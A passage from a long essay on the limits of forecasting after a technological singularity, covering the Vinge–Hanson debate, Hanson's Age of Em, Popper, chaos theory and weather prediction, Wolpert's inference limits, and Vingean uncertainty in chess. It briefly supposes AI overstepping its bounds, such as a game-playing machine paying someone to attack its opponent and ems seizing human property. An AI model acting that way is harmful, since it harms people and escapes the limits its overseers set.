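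Nielsen's better evidence came from limits that would apply to any mind, however intelligent. According to special relativity, a faster-than-light signal could be used to send messages into the past, so physicists think such signals are very likely impossible. In 1982, two groups showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Their proofs used only elementary facts physicists had known since the 1920s, which suggests that our present theories contain other limits nobody has noticed.

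Computer scientists had also proved that no computer, ordinary or quantum, can efficiently solve Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding a circuit's output given only a compressed description of the circuit. Greater speed doesn't remove this sort of limit. If each extra unit of input doubled the work, a machine a million times faster could handle only about 20 more units in the same time.

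These results let people exclude some futures with great confidence, but they leave open most of what people want to know. For example, the speed of light sets a minimum delay for a message to another star, but we can't use it to predict whether anyone will be there to send one. Nielsen was unsure how much anyone could say about social, political and economic institutions, which had proved hard to forecast even within existing societies. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who called the singularity "the Spike", was gloomier and thought that game theory and the laws of physics might be the only lessons of history that would still guide people after the middle of the 21st century.

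### Resistance from the rest of the world

Several commenters doubted that the change would be as abrupt as Vinge expected. Max More, a philosopher who helped found the Extropian movement, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". More questioned whether superintelligence would quickly follow human-level AI, and whether it would then transform the world in days or weeks. He argued that superintelligences would need money and the cooperation of others, and would mostly have to work at the pace of the organisations around them. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before they reorganised enough for productivity to improve visibly.

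The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made a mathematical version of the argument, writing that a simple resistive term can remove any singularity and that such terms always exist. In the equation for hyperbolic growth, dN/dt = aN², subtracting a resistance of bN³, where b is a positive constant, stops growth when N reaches a/b. But if the resistance is only cN, where c is another positive constant, N still goes to infinity at a finite date if it starts above c/a. Benford's claim is therefore true only of resistance that increases quickly enough as N grows.

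Vinge replied that superhuman beings would probably soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on the people left behind. If so, More's argument would apply only until a superintelligence could replace its suppliers, since until then it would have to work at their pace. More accepted something close to this when he said that physical change would take time unless advanced robotics and nanotechnology (building machines from individual molecules) came first.

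In his comment, Sandberg considered whether one small group could pull far ahead of everyone else. New technology requires knowledge from more and more fields, so a small group will usually lack some of the specialists it needs. Sandberg guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely lay somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. That would help forecasters, because a whole nation's work is hard to keep secret. However, he made few assumptions about technologies that increase intelligence, and these might allow a much smaller group to do the same.

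All these arguments are about pace, so the extra time would help foresight only if Hanson is right that people can understand superhuman minds.

### What Vinge conceded

In his replies, Vinge repeatedly fell back on the claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", which he called the mild form of his view. Peter McCluskey had complained that the mathematical sound of the word "singularity" encouraged apocalyptic thinking, and had suggested "the transcendence" or "the transcension" instead. Vinge agreed that the word's greatest weakness was its suggestion that something becomes infinite, which he had never meant.

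He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a human-level mind could understand higher ones in a general way, if perhaps slowly. He still favoured the strong version of his claim, but only because of an intuition that relied partly on assuming that superhuman minds would resemble distributed computer systems. Over the previous five or ten years, however, he had found a "more level-headed view", like Hanson's, increasingly plausible.

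Vinge then described a superhuman that people might be able to imagine. Self-awareness is probably a small part of what goes on in a person's mind, and creativity seems to come largely from the rest. A superhuman might be built the same way on a much larger scale, with a vast number of unconscious processes feeding into a top level that "might not appear to be much deeper than a human". It would seem to us like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

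People might find such a creature easy to talk to but not easy to predict, because its decisions would depend on all the processing below the top level. Sullivan gave a similar example in the open discussion. The head of a large company is an ordinary human being who makes decisions based on more information than any human could process. Sullivan concluded that, as far as superhuman accomplishments go, the singularity had already happened.

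Vinge soon moved from the mild version to a stronger one. On 19 September, he explained why he preferred "singularity" to "horizon", the word that Chislenko and others liked. To him, "horizon" suggested a change like earlier ones in technology, which people were flexible enough to absorb, and implied that whoever crossed it would remain the same person. He thought the coming change would very likely be as great as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, or, he added with a smiley, a goldfish and a human.

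Sandberg had earlier complained that many discussions end when someone says that we can't predict anything about the world after the singularity, much as a religious discussion may end with an appeal to the will of God. He was criticising the idea that people would turn into something completely unknowable. Hanson applied the complaint to Vinge's word "unknowable" and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who scolded others for trying to analyse the period. Vinge issued no rebuke, but he said that he liked speculating about superhumans and that, if the transition turned out to be slow, "it is a matter of life and death that we do so".

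Sandberg's complaint is about the effects of believing that the future is unknowable, so it doesn't show that the belief is false. But it does explain why the belief can last without much support, because people who have stopped trying to foresee something won't find out that they could have.

Vinge made some forecasts in his replies. He described a world in which AI never reaches the human level because software's effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Under this rule, which he jokingly named "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", a millionfold increase in hardware power brings only twice the gain of a thousandfold increase. He also suggested how people might tell whether a singularity was coming. If builders of the largest systems began to use nondeterministic, biological methods, a singularity was likely, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might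 be best described in terms borrowed from animals.

This was a good forecast. Fourteen years later, in 2012, a neural network (a program loosely inspired by the brain and trained on examples) won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The most capable AI systems since then have been neural networks. But Vinge was forecasting the approach to superintelligence, and he had never called that approach unknowable.

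### What remained in dispute

Vinge's replies mostly convinced Hanson that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Hanson found it hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable", and he granted that higher technologies might allow styles of thought radically different from ours. He thought the central issue was now timing. Most thoughtful people would agree that if our descendants kept improving their technology for a billion years, we would find their world very hard to envision, but Vinge expected something similar within a few years of the first superhuman AI, which he thought would arrive within decades.

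If Hanson accepted that a billion years of progress could produce a world we can hardly envision, he made a large concession, that we can't foresee the results of enough change. How many years ahead we can see would then depend on how fast the change comes. Hanson still thought of the limit as a thickening fog, but if Vinge was right about the speed of change, the fog could become very thick within one lifetime.

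Vinge defended the idea of a fast transition with his 1993 argument about natural selection and mental simulation. Hanson took this to mean that faster processors bring faster progress. He objected that progress had become much faster over the last hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and that computers had become enormously faster over the last century without much effect on the rate of progress.

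Hal Finney answered that computers might so far have contributed too little to make a difference. If machines used problem-solving methods as good as ours and had thousands or millions of times our total computing power, the world's ability to solve problems might rise in proportion. Hanson replied that if computing power kept growing at its usual rate and came to dominate the economy, output might double every two years, which is growth of about 41% a year. That is far faster than any country has sustained, but Hanson was not sure it was as fast as Vinge had in mind.

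Sullivan had described a different kind of limit in a post that July. People in 1798 couldn't predict 1898, and people in 1898 couldn't predict 1998, but Benjamin Franklin had already thought of preserving people for later revival. According to Sullivan, Vinge was worried about a horizon beyond which people couldn't imagine the possibilities at all. The commenters easily thought of possibilities, but nobody can tell whether the one that will come true was among them.

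### The Age of Em as a trial of the method

Eighteen years after the exchange, Hanson published a whole book about a world after human-level machine intelligence. An em, short for "emulation", is a working copy of a particular human brain in software. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* lists the three technologies that Hanson thinks ems require: fast, cheap computers; fast, cheap brain scanners; and detailed, working models of brain cells.

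The central prediction, subsistence wages, follows from standard economics. Once software can do a worker's job, an employer can copy it as often as needed, so the supply of workers grows until competition pushes wages down to the cost of keeping an em running. Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), predicts that ems will live on these wages in vast virtual cities, think up to a thousand times faster than people, and have a class system based on speed. He also expects copies of the same person to form clans, and ems to return to religious attitudes like those of farming societies. In his account, the economy may double every month, and retired humans will live off their investments.

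Hanson compares this method to that of historians, who have some documents and objects and use theory to fill in the rest. He says in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, that he does much the same for the future, "except there are fewer details to anchor on". In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview by Horgan, he says that if we don't know which disruptive technology will come first, we can define many scenarios and apply standard theories to each. He thinks any scenario with at least a 1% chance of happening deserves a book, and that the em scenario meets this standard.

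The economist Bryan Caplan, a friendly but persistent critic, accepted Hanson's premise for the sake of argument but attacked the conclusions he drew from it. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It, Caplan complained that the reasoning "simply isn't very rigorous". On Econlib (2016), he argued that everything depends on which people get copied, and that standard academic theory doesn't help answer that question. He expected employers to copy the most robot-like people and treat them as slaves, in which case, he argued, at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong.

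Caplan's criticism points to a general danger in building a detailed scenario from a few premises. If a forecaster makes ten independent predictions, each with a 90% chance of being right, there is a 35% chance that all ten are right, but on average nine will be. Hanson's predictions are not independent, because many of them assume that ems will have the motives of certain kinds of human being. If that assumption is wrong, most of those predictions will be wrong too.

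Hanson answered that most of his predictions would stand even if Caplan's main criticisms were correct, and challenged him to check five pages at random. In *Hanson's Predictions*, published on Bet On It, Caplan drew five from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology. On the first, Hanson argues that an em economy should grow faster than ours partly because it would replace inefficient arrangements more aggressively. Choosing pages at random was a fair way to avoid picking only the weakest passages, but the test could only compare Hanson's predictions with Caplan's judgement, since neither of them could observe an em economy.

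Other critics questioned whether forecasters should aim for such detail. A writer in the Washington Monthly found it implausible that competition reliably selects the most efficient arrangements, and preferred to identify the forces that limit the range of possible futures rather than make specific predictions. That approach is closer to Nielsen's in 1998. Two other commenters from the 1998 exchange reviewed the book. Sandberg, in aleph.se's *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, expected it to become a classic partly because most readers would disagree with large parts of it. McCluskey, in Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016), thought it too conservative to deal with later eras, when stranger minds than ems might dominate.

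McCluskey was also unsure whether human-level intelligence is hard to understand. Hanson's argument relies on a similar assumption, because people would have little reason to copy brains if they could write equally capable software first. In Fox Business' *Rule Breaker Investing*, Hanson estimated that ordinary AI would take two to four centuries to match human abilities in all areas at researchers' past rate of progress. That estimate has held up poorly. It is centuries longer than Clark's forecast for AI that builds its own successors, and nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

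If ordinary AI reaches human level before ems are developed, the age of em may never come, and most of the book's predictions could then never be tested, because they describe what would happen if ems arrived. The book shows that a careful economist can say a great deal about a world run by machine minds, but not how much of it is true. It also deals mainly with the easiest case, because an em that merely runs fast has what Vinge called weak superhumanity, which he thought ordinary human models could account for.

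Hanson claims to foresee only a short period after the transition, at least in calendar time. He told Horgan that the age of em would end when the economy changed again into something new, "I know not what". In a reply that Caplan quoted on Econlib (2016), Hanson said he expected the age to last only a year or two and added, "I can say little about what might happen after that".

A year or two is much further ahead when measured by the amount of change. If the economy doubles every month, it becomes about 4,000 times larger in one year, after twelve doublings. At growth of 3% a year, twelve doublings would take about 280 years. The fastest ems would live through a thousand subjective years in that one year. Hanson's forecast is therefore comparable to a detailed forecast for the year 2300, which few economists would attempt.

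For humans hoping to live through the era of ems, the risk per calendar year would matter more than the risk per generation of ems. Caplan calculated that if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance per calendar year would be about 40%, which implies roughly a hundred generations a year. Hanson replied that he was offering a reasonable hope and few guarantees.

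## The view that the future was never foreseeable

Some critics think a singularity would not make the future any harder to foresee than it already is. Chislenko thought most people had passed their "concept horizon" by 1998. Tyler argues in *The Singularity is Nonsense* that small uncertainties about the present grow into large ones about the future, at different speeds for different things. We can't foresee some events even a few seconds ahead, while others are predictable over billions of years. Tyler concludes that prediction doesn't break down "at a particular point in the future", and that looking very far ahead has always been difficult and always will be.

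Hanson thought people could predict more about what follows superintelligence than Vinge allowed. Tyler objects that people could never predict as far ahead as the image of a wall implies.

### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known case against foreseeing history in *The Poverty of Historicism*, which came out as a book in 1957. Marcuse (1959), in *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*, quotes its dedication to the victims of "the fascist and communist belief in Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny". By "historicism" Popper meant any theory that claims to find the laws of history and uses them to foretell its course, as Marx did when he argued that capitalism must give way to socialism. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the five steps of Popper's refutation:

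1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore the basic aim of historicism is misguided.

The first step is hard to deny. Malthus forecast mass starvation because he could not know what later generations would learn about growing food and limiting births. McDonough adds that Marx's books helped make his forecast wrong, since capitalists could read them, learn where capitalism was weak and change their practices.

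*Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper's reason for the second step, which is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had fully understood how the internet would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper admitted that this was not a proof, but said he had one elsewhere, which he published in 1982. He meant it to show that no "scientific predictor", whether a person or a calculating machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results.

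This argument applies only to the full content of a discovery. In 1990, biochemists could not know the sequence of the human genome, but Kurzweil's calculation, based on output doubling, gave a fair idea of when they would have it. Some people at the start of the 20th century predicted television without knowing how to build one. Forecasters often need only a broad outline like this, but sometimes they need more. In 1930 nobody knew whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and a forecast of the next world war that left out nuclear weapons would have missed how the war ended.

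Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects more directly that Popper has defined future knowledge as knowledge that people don't have yet. It follows trivially that we don't have it, but a definition can't show that there will be any such knowledge. Similarly, a professor can't show that a class will get some exam questions wrong by pointing out that nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to.

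That is a fair objection to Popper's claim that he had "strictly logical reasons", but it barely weakens the rest of his argument. Popper's sentence begins with the condition "if there is such a thing as growing human knowledge", and Mises Wire also treats it as likely that unknown discoveries will influence history. The argument then rests on the well-established observation that people keep learning things nobody expected.

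The same essay's other, more serious objection is that we might know one fact about the course of history, such as the end of capitalism, without knowing the whole. To rule out a particular forecast, Popper would have to show that some possible discovery could make it false. He came close to conceding this when he wrote that he had refuted only the prediction of developments that the growth of knowledge may influence. He accepted that economists could still predict what would happen under stated conditions.

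Popper's argument therefore weakens some forecasts more than others. A forecast of energy prices in 2060 is especially vulnerable, because a discovery could make it wrong in many ways. A discovery could change the date of an eclipse in 2060 only if it let people alter the Moon's orbit.

Writers on social science still disagree about how widely the conclusion applies. *Revisiting Popper* (2009) defends Marx against Popper's reading of him but accepts that sociology and economics can't supply general theories that predict large historical change. Lohse (2024) examined three arguments that social phenomena are unpredictable in principle and rejected all of them as inconsistent with social scientists' actual practice. Both could be right, since many social phenomena are not large historical changes.

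### Maxwell's singular points

Instability is a second source of unpredictability, independent of the growth of knowledge. *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will*, which the physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote for a Cambridge discussion club in February 1873, considers whether physics supports determinism. Maxwell called a system stable if an infinitely small change in its present state makes only an infinitely small difference later, and unstable if such a change can make a finite difference in a finite time. Anyone who knows the present state of an unstable system only approximately can't predict its future, even if the system follows strict laws.

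Maxwell's examples included a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, a spark that sets fire to a forest, and "the little word which sets the world a fighting". In each case, something too small to measure can release a store of energy. He called these situations "singular points". He thought that more complex systems have more of them, and that people have more than any lower organism.

But he also thought that singular points are isolated and make up very little of anyone's life, so we can often predict what people will do. Statistics work for crowds, and individuals of settled character usually act in character. He also didn't think prediction was always the right aim. Chemists of his day had a poor understanding of what made the explosive guncotton go off. Instead of trying to predict when it would explode, they looked for a kind that had never exploded in storage.

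The futurist David Wood connects Maxwell's singular points to the technological singularity, which he defines partly by outcomes that are "practically impossible to foresee". He compares it to a nuclear bomb wired to a radioactive trigger. Nobody can say when the bomb will explode, but everyone knows that the explosion will be devastating. The comparison is a good answer to people who think uncertainty is a reason to relax, but it fits poorly with his definition because the devastation is an outcome that can be foreseen. Similarly, in Maxwell's own image, someone standing on the ridge between two valleys can't tell which one a rolling stone will end up in but can see that there are two.

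Maxwell's singular points, at which a small cause can have a large effect, are also common. Every forest has dry days when a spark would be enough to start a fire, and there is no single date in history after which such points begin to appear.

### How far ahead a small error lets anyone see

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz made the idea precise in the 1960s. In a chaotic system, the gap between two nearly identical starting states grows exponentially, at least while it is small. If L is the rate of growth, an initial error is multiplied by the exponential of Lt after a time t. Setting the result equal to the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, and solving for the time, gives the prediction horizon:

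T = (1/L) × ln(tolerable error / initial error).

Suppose that errors double every two days. L is then the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 2, or about 0.35 per day.

| Tolerable error divided by initial error | Horizon |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 6.6 days |
| 100 | 13.3 days |
| 1,000 | 19.9 days |
| 1,000,000 | 39.9 days |

Measuring the present ten times more precisely always extends the forecast horizon by another 6.6 days, however precise the measurements already are. Since each tenfold improvement in instruments tends to cost more than the last, forecasters soon reach a point where the next one isn't worth paying for. But the formula sets no absolute limit on the horizon, which can be as distant as anyone likes if the initial error is small enough.

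In 1969 Lorenz described a worse possibility. The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, and the small ones change fastest. An error in one cloud spreads to the storm around it and then to the weather of a continent. Suppose that an error takes five days to spread from systems of a certain size to systems twice as large, and that each step further down in size takes 60% as long as the one above it. An error that starts at an infinitely small size then reaches the large systems after

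5 + 3 + 1.8 + 1.08 + … = 12.5 days.

The numbers are invented, but the mathematics is the same as in Chalmers's speed explosion, where infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Better instruments confine the error to smaller sizes, but each improvement extends the forecast by less, and none can extend it past 12.5 days. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) call this the "real" butterfly effect and note that Lorenz's chaotic equations of 1963 don't have it, because they don't represent motions of many sizes.

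### The two-week limit and the challenge to it

The accepted limit on weather prediction is about two weeks. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) calls the idea that the state of the atmosphere is inherently unpredictable beyond that a "long-standing paradigm". Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the figure to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, though people usually credit it to Lorenz. Charney's group found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Later studies gave slightly longer limits. One found that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In detailed simulations, errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

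Vonich and Hakim then asked whether any starting state would have produced a good forecast much further ahead. They used GraphCast, a machine-learning model that predicts the world's weather in six-hour steps. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how each change to its starting state would alter the error of the whole forecast. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times.

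The ten-day forecast error fell by an average of 86%, and by at least 77% in every case. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, tuned against 32 days of weather, practically useful skill lasted 27.5 days and detectable skill lasted 33. The adjustable numbers in the starting state amounted to only about 1.6% of the numbers in the longest stretch of weather they had to reproduce, so GraphCast was not simply memorising the answer.

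Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, since finding each starting state required knowing the weather that followed. Vonich and Hakim say so, and describe the result as an existence proof. The horizon formula gives a rough estimate of how hard it would be to find the right starting state in advance. In GraphCast, the gap between two nearly identical forecasts doubles about once a day after the first few days. Thirty doublings multiply an error by about a billion, so the starting state would have to be about a billion times more accurate than the day-30 forecast. Weather stations don't measure anything to nine digits. Even for tuning past two weeks, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic was too coarse, and Vonich and Hakim had to switch to 64-bit numbers.

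It is also not entirely clear what the adjustments corrected. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting states to a different model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, on day four, when GraphCast's fell by 62%. Part of GraphCast's improvement must therefore have come from starting states that cancelled out its mistakes. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and made small corrections to GraphCast instead, which improved the forecasts by about as much. They then adjusted both, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also helped Pangu-Weather. This narrowed the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%. The method may be able to distinguish a more accurate starting state from one that happens to offset a model's mistakes,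 though it still uses hindsight.

A deeper difficulty, according to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, is that AI weather models don't show the real butterfly effect at all. They attribute this to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. Pangu-Weather, one such model, comes in versions with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps, which captures faster changes, gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days, and its errors grew much more like those of a physics-based model. In a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere, the errors of a network trained only on the large motions grew about eight times more slowly than those of the full system.

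So a long forecast horizon in GraphCast may be weak evidence about the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim disagree, because their forecasts matched real weather rather than another run of the same model. They suggest that small motions may affect large ones less than Lorenz feared. The question is still open, but the practical limit on how far ahead we can forecast the weather has hardly changed.

Forecasters can still gain a good deal by predicting less detail. The AI models that Hassanzadeh and colleagues studied predict large weather patterns well partly because they leave out detail that would only add errors. Dong and Mengaldo (2026) went further in *S2S-JEPA*, training a model to forecast only the slowly varying parts of the atmosphere. It roughly matched the leading physics-based system and beat it on several measures five to six weeks ahead.

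A claimed limit on prediction can also turn out to be a limit of one method. By one earlier estimate, forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records, but current models learned to do it from about 40 years. The estimate was based on searching the records for a day that closely resembled today, which is not how neural networks work. Bostrom warned in 1998 against confusing what is not known with what is not knowable, and his warning applies here too.

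### Wolpert's proof

In the early 19th century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that could calculate the entire future because it knew the position of everything in the universe and all the forces at work. Chaos makes this impractical because small errors in the initial measurements grow, but an intellect with perfect knowledge would have no such errors. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) showed that Laplace was wrong in a limited sense even about a universe without chaos or quantum mechanics, if the intellect is part of that universe.

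Wolpert's later paper, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), defines an "inference device" by how someone sets it up, which determines the question, and the conclusion it gives. Because the device is inside the universe, both are facts about the universe, so someone can ask the device about them.

Suppose a machine answers questions by lighting a green lamp for yes and a red lamp for no. At ten o'clock, someone asks it whether its red lamp will be lit at eleven, when it must give its answer. Either answer will be wrong, because the red lamp is off if the machine answers yes and on if it answers no. More memory, more speed or better physics would not help, because the answer itself determines whether the red lamp is lit. Every device has at least one question like this that it can't be sure of getting right.

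A second machine could observe the first and answer correctly, but it would fail on some other question. Wolpert also proved that no universe can contain more than one "strong inference device", roughly the equivalent for inference of a universal computer.

The lamp question is contrived, and a machine that failed only on questions like it would still be an extremely good forecaster. Wolpert's result shows that no device can be guaranteed to be right about everything, but it does not limit how often a device can be right. Milder versions of the problem occur in ordinary life. A trusted forecaster who announces that a bank will fail may cause the run that ruins it, and one who announces a shortage may prompt people to prevent it. Forecasters can often allow for such reactions or keep quiet, but the machine with the lamps cannot.

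### What superintelligence would have to add

All these limits applied in 1900 as much as they will in 2100. Wolpert's limit applies equally to a superintelligence and a pocket calculator, so it is no reason to think a person would be worse at predicting the superintelligence. The limits differ from question to question, and none of them begins on a particular date. To that extent Tyler is right, and it is wrong to think that the future is fully predictable until the singularity.

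Prediction has always had a limit, but that limit could still become tighter. Vinge's milder claim, that the future after superintelligence is less knowable than the future used to be, is consistent with what Popper, Lorenz and Wolpert showed.

The horizon formula suggests two ways superintelligence could make the future harder to predict. It might increase L, the rate at which errors grow. If everything that matters happened ten times faster, a horizon of 13.3 days would shrink to 1.3. It might also increase the initial error, because forecasters would know little about the goals and abilities of the new minds. If they knew the starting state ten times less well, the same horizon would shrink only to about 6.6 days. By this reckoning, speed is the greater threat to foresight, at least for people who begin with good information. Popper's argument also points to speed, since faster discovery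 leaves less time before something new upsets a forecast.

Both changes are matters of degree. To add a new kind of limit, superintelligence would have to make forecasts unreliable that are reliable despite chaos. For example, we can predict that July in London will be warmer than January because the tilt of the Earth keeps the seasonal averages stable. Insurers rely on similar averages when they estimate how many of their customers will die next year. Those averages hold because many people live separate lives and because human bodies and habits change slowly.

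If one superintelligence made most of the important decisions, forecasters could no longer average over many decision-makers. They would have to rely on Maxwell's other case, the individual of settled character, and would need to know whether the machine had such a character. If it could also redesign human bodies and habits, the old averages would no longer predict even human behavior. That would be a break with the past, but anyone who holds that the singularity would block prediction has to argue for it directly, because it doesn't follow from chaos or from the growth of knowledge. A superintelligence might equally remove instabilities, as the chemists tried to do with guncotton, and leave the world easier to forecast than it is now.

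### Whether the formula applies to societies

People can measure L for the atmosphere by running a model twice from slightly different starting states and watching the results separate. This requires a list of the quantities that make up the state, a measure of how far apart two states are, and laws that stay the same during the forecast.

Nobody has any of these for a whole society. There is no agreed list of quantities to measure, and Popper's point is that discoveries keep adding new ones. A forecaster in 1900, for example, would have had little reason to measure the world's uranium reserves carefully. History also can't be run twice, and people, unlike clouds, can react to forecasts about them. An expression like "the Lyapunov exponent of civilization" (the Lyapunov exponent is the technical name for L) is therefore a figure of speech for now.

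The idea does apply to the simple growth equations that some people use to model a society, where it shows a difference between kinds of growth. Exponential growth at a known rate is not chaotic, however dramatic it looks. A forecaster who overestimates the starting amount by 1% will be 1% too high forever.

A small initial error matters more under hyperbolic growth. If a quantity starts at 1 and is due to become infinite after 100 years, and the forecaster again starts 1% too high, the forecast is 11% too high after 90 years and almost twice the true figure after 98. In the hundredth year, the forecast is already infinite while the real quantity is still finite. Errors in this model grow without limit as the singularity approaches, much faster than they would in an ordinary chaotic system, but the forecaster's date for the singularity is wrong by only one year in a hundred.

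## Whether a smarter agent is harder to predict

The limits that Popper, Lorenz and Wolpert described would exist even if nobody ever built a superhuman mind. The strong Event Horizon claim requires a limit that begins with such minds, and it assumes that you must be at least as smart as a mind to know what it will do. Chess is a good test of this assumption because people have decades of experience with machines that play better than they do.

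### The argument from chess

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, as *Chess and Informatics* records. A spectator who could predict the machine's move in any position could have played those moves and done just as well against Kasparov. So anyone who can't play at that level can't predict all the moves. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on the AI reference site Arbital, calls this Vinge's Principle. Deep Blue's programmers therefore gave up the ability to work out its moves in their heads when they built a machine that played better than they did.

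The argument is valid, but it only rules out predicting every move. A beginner can still predict Deep Blue's reply when its king is in check and it has only one legal move. The argument also applies only to what people can work out for themselves. Someone with an exact copy of the program and an equally fast computer could have predicted the moves by running the copy, without learning any chess.

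The principle that a smarter agent is harder to predict fails in very simple games. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where even a machine that plays perfectly can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. But this is true only if the machine can do nothing except make moves on the board. A machine that could reach the internet might pay a bystander to punch its opponent, and its options would then be as complicated as the real world.

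An agent isn't necessarily smarter than us because we can't predict its actions. Two equally strong grandmasters often choose different moves in the same position. In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Yudkowsky points out that predicting an opponent exactly takes more than equal skill, because the predictor also has to foresee the opponent's errors. A machine that picks its moves at random is harder to predict, move by move, than any champion, but almost anyone can beat it.

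### Uncertain moves and a nearly certain result

Suppose a strong engine has a 99% chance of beating a novice and makes 40 moves in the game. Suppose also that a spectator has a 50% chance of guessing each of those moves, independently of the others. The spectator's chance of guessing all 40 is (1/2)^40, or about one in 1.1 trillion, and even a much better guesser would usually fail.

| Chance of guessing each move | Chance of guessing all 40 |
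| --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 in 1.1 trillion |
| 90% | 1.5% |
| 98.3% | 50% |
| 99% | 67% |

The spectator can still be 99% sure who will win. If the engine improves, its victory becomes even more certain, though its moves may become harder to guess.

Yudkowsky's essay explains how both can be true with a thought experiment. He plays about two games of chess a year, so he can only guess weakly at Kasparov's next move. But if Kasparov had 37 legal moves, Yudkowsky could give each a probability of 1 in 37, which would be perfectly calibrated and almost useless. He could do slightly better because he can recognise some moves as suicidal.

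Yudkowsky then imagines a computer player, RYK ("Randomized Yudkowsky-Kasparov"), that chooses each move at random using the probabilities he assigned to Kasparov's moves. On every turn, his forecast of RYK's move is identical to his forecast of Kasparov's. Yet he expects to beat RYK easily and lose badly to Kasparov. If RYK plays a move he thought unlikely, it is probably a blunder, whereas if Kasparov plays one, Kasparov has probably seen something he missed.

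RYK loses because small chances of a losing move add up over a game. If Yudkowsky assigned 5% probability on each turn to moves that lose the game, RYK would have only about a 13% chance of getting through 40 moves without playing one. Kasparov also plays moves that look bad to Yudkowsky, but most of them are good.

A safe with a four-digit code is a simpler case. If you don't know the code, you should give each digit a one-in-ten chance of being pressed next, whether the person at the keypad is the owner or a stranger pressing keys at random. But you can predict that the owner will open the safe, because you know the owner's keypresses will match the code, while the stranger has one chance in 10,000.

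Arbital calls this combination of less confidence about an agent's exact actions and more confidence about their outcome "Vingean uncertainty". The idea is named after Vinge but contradicts his strongest claim, and Arbital explicitly rejects the view that people can know nothing about beings smarter than themselves.

### What a forecaster has to know

*Belief in Intelligence*, the other of Yudkowsky's two essays, explains what this kind of prediction requires. A friend is driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive, and you could do so even without knowing where in the city you started. To make that prediction, you need to know that your friend wants you to catch your flight, plans well enough to get you there and knows the city.

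A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* argued that there is nothing strange about being able to predict an agent's results but not its actions. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature months ahead, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The same is true of any control system, because it adjusts its actions to produce a particular result.

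I think this objection is right, and it strengthens Yudkowsky's case.

Predicting an outcome from a system's goal depends on the system continually correcting its course toward that goal, which a simple device can do as well as a highly intelligent agent. Greater intelligence helps only by increasing the range of obstacles the system can overcome. A thermostat, for example, can't keep a room at the set temperature on a night too cold for its heater.

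To predict the outcome of an agent's actions, a forecaster needs to know the agent's goal, have good reason to think the agent can achieve it, and be able to recognise success. The forecaster also has to judge the agent's competence relative to its opponents. Everyone knew that Deep Blue and Kasparov were both playing to win, but they were too evenly matched for anyone to predict the winner from that. For the same reason, knowing the goals of two rival superintelligences might not be enough to predict which would prevail.

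Even when all three conditions hold, the forecast covers only what the goal specifies. "Kasparov wins" fits an enormous number of final positions, and the spectator has little idea which one will occur. That doesn't matter in chess, but elsewhere people often care about what the goal leaves out, such as whether the friend driving you to the airport goes through someone's garden.

People can also recognise that a plan has worked even if they could not have judged it in advance. Yudkowsky imagines showing people in the 11th century a sketch of an air conditioner. They would not see that it was a good way to cool a house, because they lacked the physics to understand why it works. He calls an agent "strongly" uncontainable when it can win with strategies like this, which we could not recognise in advance as successful. But the same people would notice that the room was cool once the machine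 was running.

### Bostrom's three routes to prediction

Of the conditions for predicting a superintelligence, the most doubtful is that we know its goal. In 2012 Bostrom gave three ways to predict what such a mind would want. The notes in *Direct specification* summarise them as design, inheritance and convergent instrumental reasons.

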